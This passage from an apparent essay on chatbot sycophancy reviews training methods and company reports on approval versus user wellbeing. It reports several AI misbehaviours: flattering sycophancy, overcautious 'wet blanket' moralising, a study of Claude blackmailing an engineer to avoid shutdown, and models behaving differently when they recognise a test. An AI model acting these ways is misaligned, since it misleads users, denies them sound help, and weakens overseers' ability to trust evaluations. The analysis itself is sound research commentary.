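If each week counts 10% less than the last, a simulation that runs for another ten weeks could miss up to 31% of the difference. If each week counts only 1% less, a simulation that runs for another 50 weeks could still miss 60%. One simulated step is enough to show whether a television has 8K resolution, but the effects of a quarrel between brothers may take years to appear, and predictions that far ahead are unlikely to be accurate.

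The simulated customers behaved like real ones in a separate check, where Llama-3.1-70B preferred the same shop as most human participants in all ten scenarios. The same check would be worth running on personal advice, by comparing simulated outcomes with what people report some weeks later. The wellbeing mode that Anderson and colleagues propose includes follow-ups that could supply the data.

### Penalising sycophancy directly

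Other researchers leave the timing of ratings alone and try to remove the sycophancy itself. In an early attempt, Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. While a reward model scored a reply, the probe estimated how sycophantic the reply was, and the researchers subtracted a multiple of the estimate from the reward:

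$$\hat{r}=r-\lambda s$$

Here *r* is the original reward, *s* is the probe's estimate and λ sets the size of the penalty. Papadatos and Freedman chose λ by a rule of thumb, making the penalty vary three quarters as much as the reward. Shapira and colleagues later derived the smallest penalty that would stop sycophancy from rising.

They then asked a chatbot for feedback on 300 poems. They told it that the user liked the poem, told it that the user disliked it, or didn't mention the user's opinion. They used best-of-N to choose among up to 32 replies. Considering more replies made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion with the original reward, but less with the penalty.

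This showed that a penalty could work, but the researchers left its effect on general performance for later work and did not ask anyone whether the feedback was good. A chatbot that criticized every poem in the same way would also have done well on their test, because its feedback would not depend on the user's opinion.

### Giving other people a veto

In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy in personal advice, where a probe for factual errors doesn't help much. They suspected that chatbots side with users partly because they don't consider anyone else, so their method makes the chatbot imagine the other people involved.

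In one example, a busy researcher asks whether it would be all right to have an AI write their conference reviews. The model lists people the decision would affect and keeps three: the papers' authors, the conference's area chair and the user's partner. It then writes ten replies, some from those people's points of view, so that a few are likely to push back. A frozen copy of the model plays the user and each of the three people, and decides whether each would accept or veto each reply. Training favors replies that everyone accepts over replies that anyone vetoes.

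The team applied the method to four models, using sets of prompts from Myra Cheng's earlier studies. For each set, they trained a separate version of each model and tested it on 1,000 prompts not used in training. The table shows averages across the four models, and the ideal score in every row is zero.

| Measure of sycophancy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from people in how often the model endorses the user, on general advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |
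| Endorses a stated intention to do harm | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Clears a user whom Reddit readers judged to be in the wrong | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Clears both people when each tells their side of the same conflict | 62.9% | 26.6% |

These reductions are much larger than those the team got from instructions such as "Be critical." But as in Myra Cheng's earlier study, the endorsement figures leave out replies with neutral or implied verdicts, which made up most of the replies to general advice questions.

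For Qwen3-8B, the model the team studied most closely, the published figures imply that about 95 replies in 1,000 openly endorsed the user before training and about 20 openly criticised them, compared with about 137 and 145 after training. Open endorsements became more common, but open criticism increased much more, so the endorsement rate (the share of these open judgements that were endorsements) fell from 83% to 49%, close to the human rate. Implied endorsements fell from about 85% of all replies to 66%.

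More criticism is an improvement only if it is directed at users who were at fault. On the Reddit conflicts, trained Qwen also condemned more users whom readers had judged not at fault. Deciding each verdict by coin toss would clear both people in 25% of the paired stories, so the average of 26.6% is no better than chance. When the team asked about one side of a conflict twice, trained Qwen gave the same verdict 78% of the time, compared with about 55% for random answers. This shows that its verdicts weren't random, but not that it could identify who was in the right.

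The method also depends on stopping after the right number of training rounds. Qwen's endorsement rate on general advice was 83% after one round, 70% after two and 45% after three. The team had used human answers to choose the settings and suspects that further rounds would make the model too critical.

Training reduced general ability only slightly. On a standard test of following instructions, Qwen, Llama and Granite did about as well as before. Two of the four trained versions of Phi-4 did somewhat worse, with average scores falling from 70% to about 65%. That test is weak evidence of the quality of advice, and nobody outside the simulation rated the new replies. The simulated people voted only on whether a reply endorsed or challenged the user, so the comparisons did not reward the model for being kind when it disagreed. When a user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend he didn't love,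 the trained model told him that "Cheating is a betrayal of trust". He might have needed to hear that, but he might also have ended the conversation.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they take no position on which replies are best for people psychologically, so their results can't establish a Pareto improvement in approval and wellbeing. The veto protects people like the sister-in-law in the pregnancy story, which is a good reason to use the method, but it may sometimes leave the user worse off. For example, if a woman asks whether to leave a controlling partner and the simulated partner vetoes every reply that supports her leaving, no such reply can win a comparison.

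### What companies have published

Companies have far more users to study than academic researchers do, but they have mainly published data on how their chatbots behave. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports the effects of an October update to GPT-5. OpenAI wrote guidelines for sensitive conversations with help from mental health experts, trained the model to follow them, and then measured how often its replies fell short of them. The two middle columns show the percentage reductions in such replies.

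| Type of conversation | Real conversations, compared with GPT-5 in August | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test: replies that met the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% in August, 97% in October |
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% in August, 92% in October |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% in August, 91% in October |

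The new replies aren't cold. In one example, a user says they prefer talking to AIs. The model thanks them, says it wants to add to what other people give the user, not replace it, and asks what makes these conversations easier. A reply like this might prompt someone to call a friend, or it might strike them as a brush-off and send them to a different chatbot.

OpenAI published no figures on what users thought of the change and did not follow up on their wellbeing. A survey would have been feasible, since the company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, over a million people, showed possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT's head declared a "Code Orange" that month. It concerned GPT-5 in general, but it is a reason not to assume that approval stayed the same.

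The clinicians provide some independent evidence, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The automated test is less independent, because OpenAI used the same guidelines to train the model and to track its performance. The model's score of 97% shows that it had learned to follow the guidelines, but not that following them is good for people.

OpenAI has once published a safety result alongside a check on what users preferred, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). The article describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, so that ChatGPT can be more careful if a user who has mentioned suicide later makes an ambiguous request. In tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In everyday chats, the company found "no meaningful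 user preference" between replies written with and without the notes.

This is the right kind of comparison, but OpenAI gave no numbers and no margin. It also asked about conversations in which the notes should rarely make a difference, so even a strong dislike among distressed users would barely change the average. To show whether caution lowers approval, OpenAI would have to report the preferences of the people who received the more cautious replies.

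In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) claimed a Pareto improvement because the model handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and was also more helpful with legitimate ones. This is an advance on a long-standing problem, since a model can easily become safer by refusing too much. But greater helpfulness and safety of this kind don't necessarily mean that users like the model more or are happier. The model also followed OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance more closely in difficult conversations with users under 18, but the company gives no ratings from teenagers alongside that result.

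Anthropic has reported a change that looks more like a trade-off. In June 2026, it wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Both are measures of the model's behavior, so they don't show whether users liked it more or less. But most people dislike being discouraged for no good reason, so some of the approval lost in such a change would be lost without any benefit to users' wellbeing.

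Anthropic also tests its models on what it calls user wellbeing, but it grades the models' replies and doesn't measure how users are doing. Newer models haven't consistently done better on these tests. Anthropic found some regressions in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded to people discussing suicide and self-harm. In July, it reported that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as the model before it, and in September it described the results for Mythos 5.1 as mixed.

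### Why a better score may not carry over

Training a model on examples that resemble a test can raise its score without changing how it behaves elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found this while trying to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the test, in which the model behaved well. This reduced misbehavior on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained why the model was behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in a separate set of audits, and they warn that it can make the remaining problems harder to detect.

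The researchers got better results by training on conversations they wrote in which a user, rather than the model, faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice. This reduced misbehavior on the original test just as much with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in the audits. Most of the benefit came from having Claude revise each answer to fit its constitution. Without that step, misbehavior rose to 19%.

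The same thing could happen with sycophancy or emotional reliance, though none of this evidence was about either. A chatbot trained on hundreds of conversations in which users say they prefer it to people might learn to suggest seeing friends whenever someone says that. It might still keep a lonely man talking about stamps until three in the morning, because he never mentions being lonely. A company could check for this by testing the chatbot on kinds of dependence that its guidelines don't describe.

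Recent models can also tell when someone is testing them. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2 had recognised a test and that this had shaped one of its choices. Anthropic did not estimate how much the model's behavior changed as a result. If a model flatters people less when it recognises a test, its sycophancy score would look too good. OpenAI's figures from real conversations are less open to this problem, so the estimated 80% reduction in poor replies about emotional reliance is more informative than the higher score on the automated test.

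### Better judgment or just more criticism

A chatbot can become less sycophantic by criticising everyone more or by getting better at recognising which users deserve criticism. Suppose 100 users are in the right and 100 are in the wrong.

| | Backs users who are right | Backs users who are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 90 | 70 |
| Stricter chatbot | 60 | 35 |
| Chatbot with better judgment | 90 | 35 |

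The stricter chatbot agrees half as often with people who were wrong, but it also disagrees with 30 more people who were right. It would probably lose approval, since raters dislike undeserved pushback. Some of those 30 people might also drop a reasonable complaint or apologise to someone who had mistreated them. The chatbot with better judgment loses approval only among people who wanted support they didn't deserve.

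Training can improve approval and wellbeing together if it improves a chatbot's judgment, but making the chatbot stricter trades one for the other. Claude Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic but also more discouraging, so it may have become slightly stricter. Hatgis-Kessell's method seems to have improved Qwen's judgment while also making it stricter. Qwen condemned innocent users more often, but a combined measure of its accuracy on innocent users and users at fault still improved. Hindsight training gives the clearest example of room to improve both approval and wellbeing, because the chatbot already had the facts about each product and only had to stop misrepresenting them. But researchers had trained that small model only on immediate ratings of its sales advice. Commercial chatbots also learn from expert reviews and written standards, so they may have less room for this kind of improvement.

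Companies can use existing methods to measure how much room is left to improve wellbeing without losing much approval. OpenAI could run an A/B test comparing the current version of ChatGPT with a less sycophantic one, decide in advance how large a drop in ratings and return visits it would accept, and ask both groups a few weeks later about loneliness, regret and the people around them. With 20,000 answers from each group, the test could detect a difference in wellbeing of about 0.03 standard deviations. If only one person in ten replied, OpenAI would need to ask 400,000 people, or about one in every 2,500 of its weekly users.
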